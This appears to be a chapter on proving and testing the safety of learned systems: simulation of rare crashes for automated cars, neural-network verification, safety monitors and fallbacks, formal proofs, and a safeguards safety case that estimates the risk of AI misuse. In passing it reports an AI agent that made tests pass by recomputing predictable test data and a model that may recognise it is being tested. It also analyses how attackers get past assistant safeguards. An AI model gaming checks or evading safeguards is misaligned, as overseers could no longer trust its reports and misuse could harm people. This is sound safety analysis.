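Simulation can produce as many dangerous situations as testers need. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on the road. But ordinary simulated driving is as uneventful as ordinary real driving, so testers use rare-event sampling, which makes dangerous situations common in the simulation and then corrects the results for their increased frequency.

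Let $f(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ on the road and $g(x)$ its probability in the simulator. The tester gives each simulated crash the weight $f(x)/g(x)$ and averages over all $N$ runs:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one encounter out of a million, and the automated car hits it in 1% of those cases. The probability of a crash is then 10⁻⁸ per encounter, so a tester would need ten billion ordinary encounters to see about a hundred crashes. If a simulator makes the car ahead brake violently in half of all encounters, 20,000 runs are enough to see as many. Weighting each crash by 2 × 10⁻⁶ corrects for the extra violent braking, and the estimate is again 10⁻⁸ per encounter. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a version of this approach in which simulated drivers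 learn dangerous manoeuvres made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The gain depends on inputs that the simulator cannot provide. The figure of one in a million has to come from road data, and if it is wrong by a factor of three, so is the estimate. The method also measures only the dangers that $g$ includes. If the car crashes when the vehicle ahead drops a ladder, and the simulator has no ladders, the estimate will be too low, even if it is precise.

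Testers check a simulator by replaying recorded drives and comparing the simulated car's behaviour with the real one's. They also run the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator, and compare how often common events such as hard braking occur in simulation and on the road. In the example above, a simulator that wrongly shows the car stopping in another 1% of violent encounters would halve the estimated risk. By the $3/p$ rule, testers need about 300 staged encounters without a disagreement between simulator and track to show with 95% statistical confidence that such errors occur less than 1% of the time. A crew can afford to stage that many braking tests with a foam target, but it may not be possible to test camera images in freezing fog that many times.

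Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would avoid many human mistakes. But the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it provides no evidence about crashes that only a machine would have, such as driving into a flooded lane.

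Another shortcut is to count events more frequent than crashes, such as takeovers by a test driver. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on the trend in takeovers. As the car improves, test drivers trust it more and watch it less closely, so they may fail to intervene when they should, which would reduce the number of takeovers while increasing the danger.

### A fleet of careful users

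Waymo's crash figures include things that ordinary people do and test crews do not, because its cars carry the public. A test with employees as passengers would probably have missed this behaviour. In seven months of Waymo's crash reports, a teenager got out of a moving car, which ran over the teenager's foot, and an SUV driver seems to have reversed into a Waymo twice on purpose (Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026)). Among 45 serious crashes in an earlier period, three happened because passengers opened doors into traffic (Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*).

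Showing that the motorway assistant in the worked example meets its limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour would require ten million hours of driving without one. Suppose professional drivers achieve this and nobody tapes over the camera. The test then includes no hours with the monitor defeated, so as far as the statistics can show, the probability of a serious crash in such an hour could be anything up to 1. If customers defeat the monitor in 0.1% of their hours, this could add up to 10⁻³ crashes per hour to the total, more than 3,000 times the limit. Another hundred million hours of the same testing would not change this number.

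Staging the misuse is much more efficient. To bound the risk at 10⁻⁴ per hour, testers need 30,000 crash-free hours with the monitor defeated, whereas customers would have to drive 30 million hours to produce that many. But testers cannot let drivers sleep at 130 km/h, and people in a simulator know that they are safe. The maker would still need to know how often customers defeat the monitor.

Testing with a fleet of ordinary customers avoids most of these problems because every kind of use occurs at its natural frequency. The assistant's true rate in the example is 2.53 × 10⁻⁷, only slightly below the limit, so the calculation for a slightly better driver applies and gives about 310 million hours and 78 serious crashes. The fleet of 2.5 million cars would drive that many hours in less than four months, but the maker would have to sell the cars first.

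## Can mathematics prove that a learned system is safe?

Testing covers only the situations in which someone ran the system, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Engineers use formal verification to prove that a mathematical model of the system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Such a proof contributes only to verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, separates this from validation, which checks whether the specification describes the right system.

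### A proof for a very small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, with one hidden unit $h$ and one output $y$:

$$h=\max(0,\;2x_1-x_2),\qquad y=3-h.$$

The task is to prove that $y$ is always positive. The smallest possible value of $2x_1-x_2$ is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are above zero, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and $h$ lies in [1.2, 1.8]. Subtracting $h$ from 3 gives $y$, which therefore also lies in [1.2, 1.8] and is always positive. This method, called bound propagation, works the same way through many layers.

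Bounds can be correct but too loose to be useful. For example, an added output $z=h-2x_1$ might be required to stay below −0.25. For these inputs $z$ equals $-x_2$, which is never above −0.4, so the property holds. But interval arithmetic treats $h$ and $x_1$ as if they varied independently, so it combines the largest $h$, 1.8, with the smallest $2x_1$, also 1.8, and gives an upper bound of 0. Cutting the range of $x_1$ in half and bounding each half separately lowers the bound to −0.2, and cutting it into quarters lowers it to −0.3, which proves the property.

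A better description of the set avoids the splitting. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes, which are sets of points reached from a centre by moving a limited amount in each of several directions. Writing $x_1=1+0.1\epsilon_1$ and $x_2=0.5+0.1\epsilon_2$, with each $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1, gives $z=-0.5-0.1\epsilon_2$. The shared term in $\epsilon_1$ cancels, and the bounds are exact. They would be looser if $2x_1-x_2$ could be either positive or negative, because the zonotope would have to cover both branches of the maximum.

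*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the general problem. For a network $\Phi$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $S$ of unsafe outputs, the verifier must show that

$$\forall x\in X:\quad \Phi(x)\notin S.$$

An exact verifier can check every combination of hidden units being above or below zero, because the network is linear for each combination. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. For large networks, people therefore usually use approximate verifiers, which are sound (they never prove a false property) but incomplete (they may fail to prove a true one). The strongest tools start with approximate bounds and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

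### From aircraft advisories to photographs

The field's oldest standard benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write down what the networks should do. One property requires that a network never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, checking whether a network met a property like this took researchers from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

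The annual competition for network verifiers shows the tools' progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 queries and refuted it in 47, so in about a quarter of the queries the network violates the property in some encounters.

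| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters | Property | Result of the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems with a learned safety certificate | 1,000–4,000 | The system never leaves its safe set, from any state in a bounded region | 6 proved, 6 refuted, of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice for a whole class of encounters | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label of one picture | 123 proved, of 200 |
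| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 0 proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same, for anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 proved, of 18 |

Verifiers check much weaker properties on the networks with millions of parameters. A proof for VGG-16 covers one photograph and its near-copies, whereas a proof for a control system covers its behaviour over time from every state in the region. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16 and harder to verify. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply their inputs together in ways that are difficult to bound. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but that benchmark contains few false properties, so a verifier that wrongly accepts them may go undetected.

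The traffic-sign networks recognised between 82% and 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. For most of the queries, the winning tool found a small change to the image that altered the network's answer. No tool proved, for any query, that such a change was impossible.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, a verifier could also prove that the correct answer would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the answer would withstand such changes for 35.5%.

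Verifiers are programs too, and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. Some of these were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs of safety. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers while the deployed network uses rounded ones. If an output must stay above zero, a lower bound of 1.2 leaves enough room for rounding, but a bound of 0.0000001 may not. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that tools output a proof that a separate program can check.

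### No formula for a pedestrian

The general problem requires a set $S$ of unsafe outputs for each set $X$ of inputs. For a pedestrian detector, $X$ should contain every image that shows a pedestrian, but nobody can write a formula over pixel values that picks out those images. Such a formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the car would not need a learned one.

Researchers therefore prove local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer for a picture labelled by a person stays the same when the pixels change slightly. This rules out a real kind of failure, but the allowed changes are very small. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 queries. If a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change completely, and the proof for the earlier picture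 no longer applies. The method also provides no proof for pictures that nobody has labelled.

Another approach uses a second network to define the property to be proved. In a driving benchmark, an image generator takes a distance and four random numbers and draws a car at that distance. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance from the image to within a set margin. With only five inputs, the tools could settle 20 of 21 queries, proving 8 and refuting 12. Such a proof covers a whole range of scenes instead of one photograph and its near-copies, but it assumes without proof that the generator draws cars as a camera would record them.

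The difficulty is greater with text because sentences have no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. A benchmark in the same competition includes a filter for medical questions. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways without changing the meaning, used a language model to convert the versions to points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier checks whether a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The 1,080 boxes tested include some for a filter that detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot. The best tools proved that the classification was correct throughout 418 boxes and refuted this for the other 662. Even a box that passes may miss a paraphrase that the designers did not think of, and it may contain points that correspond to no sentence.

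A "harmful request" is even harder to specify. A nurse or a poisoner could ask the same question about a drug's lethal dose, so nothing in the text alone distinguishes them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no mathematical model yet adequately describes both changes of meaning and tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Checking every possible input is impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A proof therefore has to use the structure of the model and of the permitted inputs. Researchers have begun to do this for parts of models. For GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million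 parameters, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on how strongly individual components in the first two layers attend to different words, but these bounds do not limit what the model writes.

### Between the model and the world

Even a precise specification covers only the world it describes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people want and what the requirements state, from a model gap, between the real world and the assumed one. In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The agent made it six times faster by having it recalculate the predictable test data on demand instead of storing them, and every test passed. The requirements didn't state that the program must store data, and no test used unpredictable data. A proof that the program met its requirements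 on the assumed data would still have been correct.

For the motorway assistant, a proof about the lane-keeping network might assume that the windscreen is clean and that the camera points in the direction the designers intended. A chip in the glass or a replacement windscreen can make one of these assumptions false without changing any of the network's parameters. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to that car.

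A proof that covers misuse also needs a model of the user. If the model allows any driver action, hardly any safety property holds, since the driver can steer into a wall. The proof therefore has to assume limits on the driver's actions, for instance that the driver takes over correctly within two seconds of a warning. In Patel and Jung's simulator study, some drivers responded too late or steered badly, and a theorem based on that assumption would not have covered them.

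*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) suggests treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently. An engineer can describe the weather with measured frequencies because it does not react to the car. People who try to defeat a safety measure do react, so the engineer should assume the worst they could do within limits set by laws and expert knowledge. This makes the proof robust to clever users, but somebody still has to choose the limits. If the model includes taping over the camera but not hanging a weight on the steering wheel, the proof does not cover drivers who use a weight.

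### A verified monitor around an unverified part

A maker can avoid many of these problems by proving something about a simpler part of the system. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) recommends leaving the learned component unverified and surrounding it with conventional safety functions. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches control to a simple fallback before anything dangerous happens. The maker then has to show that the monitor reacts in time, that the fallback can always avoid an unsafe state from the point where it takes over, and that neither the monitor nor the AI can interfere with the fallback.

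Emergency braking shows how such a proof works. Let $d$ be the distance to a stationary obstacle, $v$ the car's speed and $b$ the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee. The car needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the safe set $S$ contains all states in which

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

After $t$ seconds of braking, the speed is $v-bt$ and the remaining distance is $d-vt+\tfrac12bt^2$. The margin between this distance and the new stopping distance is

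$$\Big(d-vt+\tfrac12bt^2\Big)-\frac{(v-bt)^2}{2b}\;=\;d-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Braking therefore leaves the margin unchanged. If the car starts inside $S$, it stays inside $S$ until it stops short of the obstacle. Rueß and Burton write this condition as $EB(S)\subseteq S$, which means that emergency braking from a safe state leads only to safe states. Engineers call such a property an invariant.

The monitor can leave the learned planner in control as long as one more control cycle, even at full acceleration, would end inside $S$. Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h, the brakes guarantee 6 m/s², a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor must brake once the obstacle is 113.5 metres away. The proof requires no information about the planner, which could be a network of any size and could keep learning while the car is in service.

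But the proof requires true values of $d$, $v$ and $b$. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 3 m/s², a car that starts braking 113.5 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 90 km/h. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to five metres, the monitor can add five metres to the threshold. A larger threshold doesn't help if a learned detector misses the lorry altogether. Rueß and Burton note that sensing often relies on machine learning, so the verified logic may depend on the component it was meant to guard. Using radar and lidar with simple rules reduces this dependence. *Certified Control* proposes that the planner should have to supply evidence that the road ahead is clear, such as selected lidar readings, for a small verified monitor to check.

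In moving traffic, the proof also depends on assumptions about other drivers. Suppose the vehicle in front is also travelling at 130 km/h and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It needs 81.5 metres to stop, and the assistant's car needs 108.7, so the gap must be about 27 metres plus the distance the assistant's car covers before it starts braking. If the vehicle in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops within a few metres and the gap is far too short. Always keeping the full stopping distance would remove the assumption, but other drivers would keep pulling into the space. When someone cuts in 15 metres ahead, the state may already be outside $S$, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

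The theorem also doesn't cover several kinds of misuse. A driver may override the braking by pressing the accelerator, as George McGee overrode Autopilot's speed limit before the fatal crash in Key Largo. Worn tyres and an overloaded trailer make $b$ smaller than the maker assumed. Someone who knows that the car always brakes can step in front of it to make it stop. The proof covers only collisions with something ahead, so it does not rule out a collision with the car behind.

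Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that a monitor also limits the AI, because it discards any action it cannot recognise as safe, even one better than the conventional action. Each unnecessary intervention makes the system less reliable. They prefer a less reliable system to an unsafe one, and they are probably right for a car that can pull over. This is less clear for an aircraft in flight or a ventilator, which cannot just stop.

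Software agents can have envelopes too, if the property concerns their actions instead of the meaning of their words. Unlike "the agent never helps a fraudster", "the agent never writes outside this folder" has an exact definition in the operating system, and a small access controller can enforce it whatever the model produces. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Work on provable mechanisms against specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission, ranked ninth in importance and still has to be done.

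### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more ambitious programme that tries to prove that an AI system's effects on the world are safe. It has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing that harm never happens. For the motorway assistant, the world model would describe the car, the traffic and the driver, and the specification would be the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour.

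The proposal makes every assumption visible, so critics can challenge the world model without understanding the AI. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the tools.

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that the world model is the weak point. Supporters of provable safety had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably never make anything dangerous. Such a proof would need a formal model of what an arbitrary DNA sequence does in a human body, and biologists have nothing close to one. Supporters can answer that a machine could accept only sequences on a list of known harmless ones. That guarantee would be useful, though much narrower than one covering every sequence a researcher might want.

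He and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind are too conservative, meaning that they reject many systems that are in fact safe. They also observe that nobody has been able to establish that an automated vehicle will never crash on real roads. They propose aiming for a probabilistic guarantee instead:

$$E_{P(x;\phi,\pi)}[f(x)]<\theta.$$

Here $x$ is a scenario, $\phi$ describes the behaviour of the system, $\pi$ describes its environment, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the scenario ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. The left-hand side is the average failure rate, so this is the aggregate form of the claim, proved rather than estimated. Some scenarios may end in failure as long as they are rare enough. The prover can use statistical methods and lower $\theta$ step by step as the system improves. For robots that handle objects, $\theta$ could be 10⁻⁴ per item.

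This is a more realistic target, but it still requires a very accurate model of how often situations occur. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world assign to any event in an hour of driving. Then

$$P_{\text{world}}(\text{crash})\;\le\;P_{\text{model}}(\text{crash})+\delta.$$

Suppose a proof shows that the crash rate in the model is 10⁻⁷ per hour, below the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the model omits a situation that arises in one hour out of 100,000, $\delta$ is at least 10⁻⁵. If $\delta$ is exactly 10⁻⁵, the proof guarantees only that the real crash rate is at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 34 times the limit. The real rate may be much lower, because not every omitted situation leads to a crash, but showing that requires data from the road.

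For general-purpose models, the programme is still mostly a plan. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, most defences used with language models, including training on human feedback, do not yet have provable guarantees, although proofs of individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters. If they do, the remaining problem will be to specify properties of these models that are worth proving.

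### What the impossibility results rule out

Some authors argue that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, published in April, concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case in which an AI complies with a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string of bits $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it is low for a million zeros and high for a million coin tosses. In this paper, $x$ encodes an input, the AI's output and the policy, and $P(x)$ means that the output complies. The theorem holds for any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list. It states that, for every large enough number $n$, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

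$$P(x)\;\wedge\;K(x)>n.$$

If the system could prove statements of the form $K(x)>n$ for arbitrarily large $n$, a small program could search through its proofs for the first one showing that $K(x)>n$ for some $x$, then print that $x$. The program needs a fixed number of bits plus roughly $\log n$ bits to store $n$. For large $n$ this is far less than $n$, so $x$ would have a description shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts $K(x)>n$.

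The proof is correct, but it rests entirely on the second half of the statement. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a formal system cannot prove $K(x)>n$ for large $n$, and adding "and the output complies" does not change that. The theorem does not imply that compliance alone is unprovable. Suppose the policy is that a car's stopping distance must be shorter than the measured gap, and $x$ also contains gigabytes of random camera noise. A simple program can read the two distances and compare them, and a formal system can prove the result. The formal system cannot prove that the noise is incompressible, but that has no bearing on safety.

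Hasan's broader corollary, that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above some complexity, therefore fails for any policy that a program can check in finite time. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof to each case, which would be futile if complex cases had no proofs.

Older results have similar limits. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's undecidability theorem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. But his theorem rules out only a procedure that answers correctly for every program. A verifier may answer "unknown", as approximate network verifiers do, and engineers can choose to build only systems they can verify. They did this with seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

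Undecidability does not apply to a single pass through a network of fixed size. ACAS Xu has five inputs, and if each is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations. That is far too many to try, but the number is finite, so a procedure that always gives the right answer exists. Rice's theorem matters more for agents that run in loops with unlimited memory, though a developer can avoid it by limiting the number of steps. The practical obstacles are computing time, specification and the accuracy of the world model.

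### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was another serious obstacle. The proof for seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took around 20 person-years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It appeared on 20 November, and Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

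A reader can trust this result without reading 17 million lines, as long as they trust the checking program and confirm that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement fits on one line, and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. It is not about the physical world, so it needs no world model.

A computer could check a safety proof for the motorway assistant just as reliably, but people would still have to agree on what counts as a serious crash, how drivers behave and how slippery roads get. The checker would not detect a mistake in any of these. If the assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a gap that is both over 200 metres and under 100 metres, then every conclusion follows from them, including that the car is safe. An AI rewarded for finished proofs could arrive at such a loophole, much as the agent in the storage example did, so people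 need to check that realistic situations satisfy the assumptions.

AI also helps build the verification tools. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to produce a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and unlike the winner, it received no penalty for a wrong answer.

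Specifications are harder to automate. *ConVer* (2026) had language models write contracts, which state what each part of a program may assume and must guarantee, so that a conventional tool could verify the program piece by piece. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, succeeded on 7 of 11 difficult programs, and the quality of the contracts limited the results. Stronger models will probably write better contracts, which can be tested by checking whether the whole proof succeeds, but no such test exists for whether a specification captures what people want. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a model trained on people's past judgements could match all of them and still differ on new cases, and that a formal substitute for human judgement would amount to a "human simulator". They expect human judgement and realistic evaluation to become the main bottlenecks as programs become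 easier to write.

Robotics already provides evidence for this. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) review AI agents that write programs for robots and laboratory equipment. They find that the programs are becoming easier to produce, while trustworthy evidence about their physical effects remains hard to obtain. On one test of recognising whether a robot had completed its task, the best of thirteen AI judges reached a balanced accuracy of only 77%, where guessing would score 50%. About a quarter of the failed robot trials in one analysis involved a success condition that was missing from the instructions or contradicted them. A robot could still do the wrong thing even if its program were correctly proved to meet such a condition.

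## Can the risk from deliberate misuse be bounded?

Ice forms on a certain number of nights a year, whether or not a car can cope with it. Attacks do not arrive at a fixed rate in this way. People who misuse a system on purpose look for its weaknesses, tell each other what they find, and change their approach when a safeguard stops them. As in the misuse pathway, the expected yearly loss from one route to harm is

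$$R = a\times p\times D,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the average damage per success.

Damage is easiest to measure for common crimes such as ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, because victims and insurers keep records that don't exist for attacks that have never happened. Testers can estimate part of $p$ by trying to get past the safeguards, though an attacker who gets past them still has other steps to complete. The number of attempts is the hardest to measure, because a developer can count the requests its monitors flag but not the ones they miss, which probably come disproportionately from the most skilful users. Safeguards also change $a$, because some people give up and others move to a competitor's model. When people switch models, the first developer's figures improve but the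 victims are no safer.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a safeguard fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails at least once in 10,000 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

After 30,000 attempts it is 95%. A service with millions of users can reach that number quickly.

Independence is the optimistic case. If the attempts are independent, the average number of successes in 10,000 attempts is one. Now suppose that the first person to succeed publishes the method and everyone after that uses it. Attempt number $j$ then succeeds whenever anyone has succeeded by that point, so the average number of successes is

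$$\sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000}\left(1-0.9999^{\,j}\right)\approx 3{,}680.$$

The chance of at least one success is still 63%, but the expected harm is thousands of times greater. If the developer closes each weakness within 100 attempts of its discovery, the average falls to about 100, so the speed of the response matters as much as the strength of the safeguard.

Ordinary faults, like deliberate misuse, can affect many copies of a system at once, as Waymo's trouble with flooded lanes could have. But a car's poor handling of storms doesn't make storms more frequent, whereas news of a weakness attracts people who want to exploit it.

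### Likelihood in safety and security engineering

Safety engineers express likelihood as a frequency. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours into one every 114,155 aircraft-years. Engineers can justify such a figure because metal fatigue does not depend on what anyone knows about the aircraft.

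Security engineers rate a lock by how much effort a particular kind of attacker would need to defeat it, rather than by a failure rate. The American safe rating TL-30, for example, means that skilled testers with specified tools could not open the door in 30 minutes of working time. For cyberattacks, the RAND Corporation uses a scale from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A security engineer might say that a network withstands attackers up to OC3 without estimating how often anyone will attack it.

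Neither the frequency of past attacks nor the effort an attack requires is enough on its own to bound the risk from misuse. Last year's frequency goes out of date when attackers learn something new. A statement about effort stays valid longer, but it can't be used to calculate the risk until someone estimates how many people would make that effort.

### Measuring the effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to convert the effort needed to evade safeguards into an estimate of risk. In its example, a developer runs a hypothetical AI assistant on its own servers. Without safeguards, the assistant could give people real help in causing some large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a limit $T$ to the expected harm.

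The developer first narrows the claim to novices whom the assistant helps along one particular route to harm, because experts judge from capability tests that the assistant could exceed the limit in no other way. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work on causing the harm, so a single bad request does not count.

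Experts then write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Paid testers try to get useful answers from the safeguarded assistant, and the developer records how long they take. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. The developer then plots requests fulfilled against time spent for each tester.

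Several details of the test make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger. Testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. The testers are specialists in this kind of testing, earn bonuses for succeeding, and own no shares in the company. Bans would interrupt their search, so during the main test the developer instead adds a time penalty each time it would have banned an account. A second team measures how long a banned user would need to regain access.

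### From effort to risk

Hours of effort become a risk estimate through two further curves, which experts have to supply. One is the time-cost curve $p(t)$, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time $t$ on it. The other is willingness to pay, $f(t)$, which describes how long people are prepared to keep trying. The yearly risk is

$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this with no assistant, with an unrestricted assistant and with the safeguarded one. Safeguards stretch the time-cost curve. If $t$ of useful work costs an extra $E(t)$ spent on getting past them, then

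$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\big(t+E(t)\big)=p_{\text{unrestricted}}(t).$$

The assistant's contribution to the risk, or uplift, is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues' formula for the risk with no assistant contains the unrestricted assistant's curve, which appears to be a mistake. Using that curve contradicts their definitions and would make any safeguarded assistant seem to reduce the risk.

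In this invented example, 100 people a year make an attempt, and the safeguards triple the time any work takes. Someone who persists for nine months therefore gets as far as they would have in three months with the unrestricted assistant.

| How long the person persists | People per year | Chance of success with no assistant | Unrestricted assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
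| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 5 | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.15 | 2.70 | 0.50 |

If each successful misuse does $10 million of damage, the unrestricted assistant adds $25.5 million of damage a year and the safeguarded one adds $3.5 million. Only the safeguarded assistant stays within a limit of $5 million a year.

The safeguards stop everyone who gives up after a month. Half of the remaining risk comes from the five most persistent people, who are also the hardest to count. If there were 15 of them, the safeguarded assistant would add $6.5 million of risk and exceed the acceptable limit. Even if the tests of the safeguards were flawless, the verdict would still depend on how many such people there are, and nobody has surveyed them.

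### A month to respond

Testers spend far less time searching for weaknesses before release than users do afterwards. Suppose that each hour of searching has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a weakness that can be exploited for every request. Twenty testers working 100 hours each would have an 18% chance of finding it. If 100,000 users spent an hour each, the chance that at least one found it would be over 99.99%.

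Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing while the assistant is in service. The testers also look for methods that others have published or offered for sale. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

A simulation of the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether, tests whether reacting within a month is fast enough. The risk rises gradually because people still need weeks or months to finish an attempt at misuse. With the example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer who reacts within one month stays below it.

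Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary. The response needs to take less time than the attack, so a month is too long if the unrestricted assistant would let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open question.

### How the assumptions could fail

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers need | Attackers take a route to harm that the experts did not consider |
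| Testers are more capable than the people who will misuse the assistant | A skilled person finds a weakness and gives it to novices |
| An attempt takes at least two weeks | A more capable model does most of the work in hours |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed | News of a weakness attracts more people |
| Attempts are independent | People share methods and learn from each other's mistakes |
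| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also saves money, or convinces people that they could succeed |
| Safeguards do not change what people ask for | People ask only for what the safeguards let through and get the rest elsewhere |
| Extra requests in a day bring no benefit | Software agents make productive use of thousands |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in service | The model recognises the test |
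| The safeguards stay in place | Someone steals the model, or the developer relaxes the safeguards |

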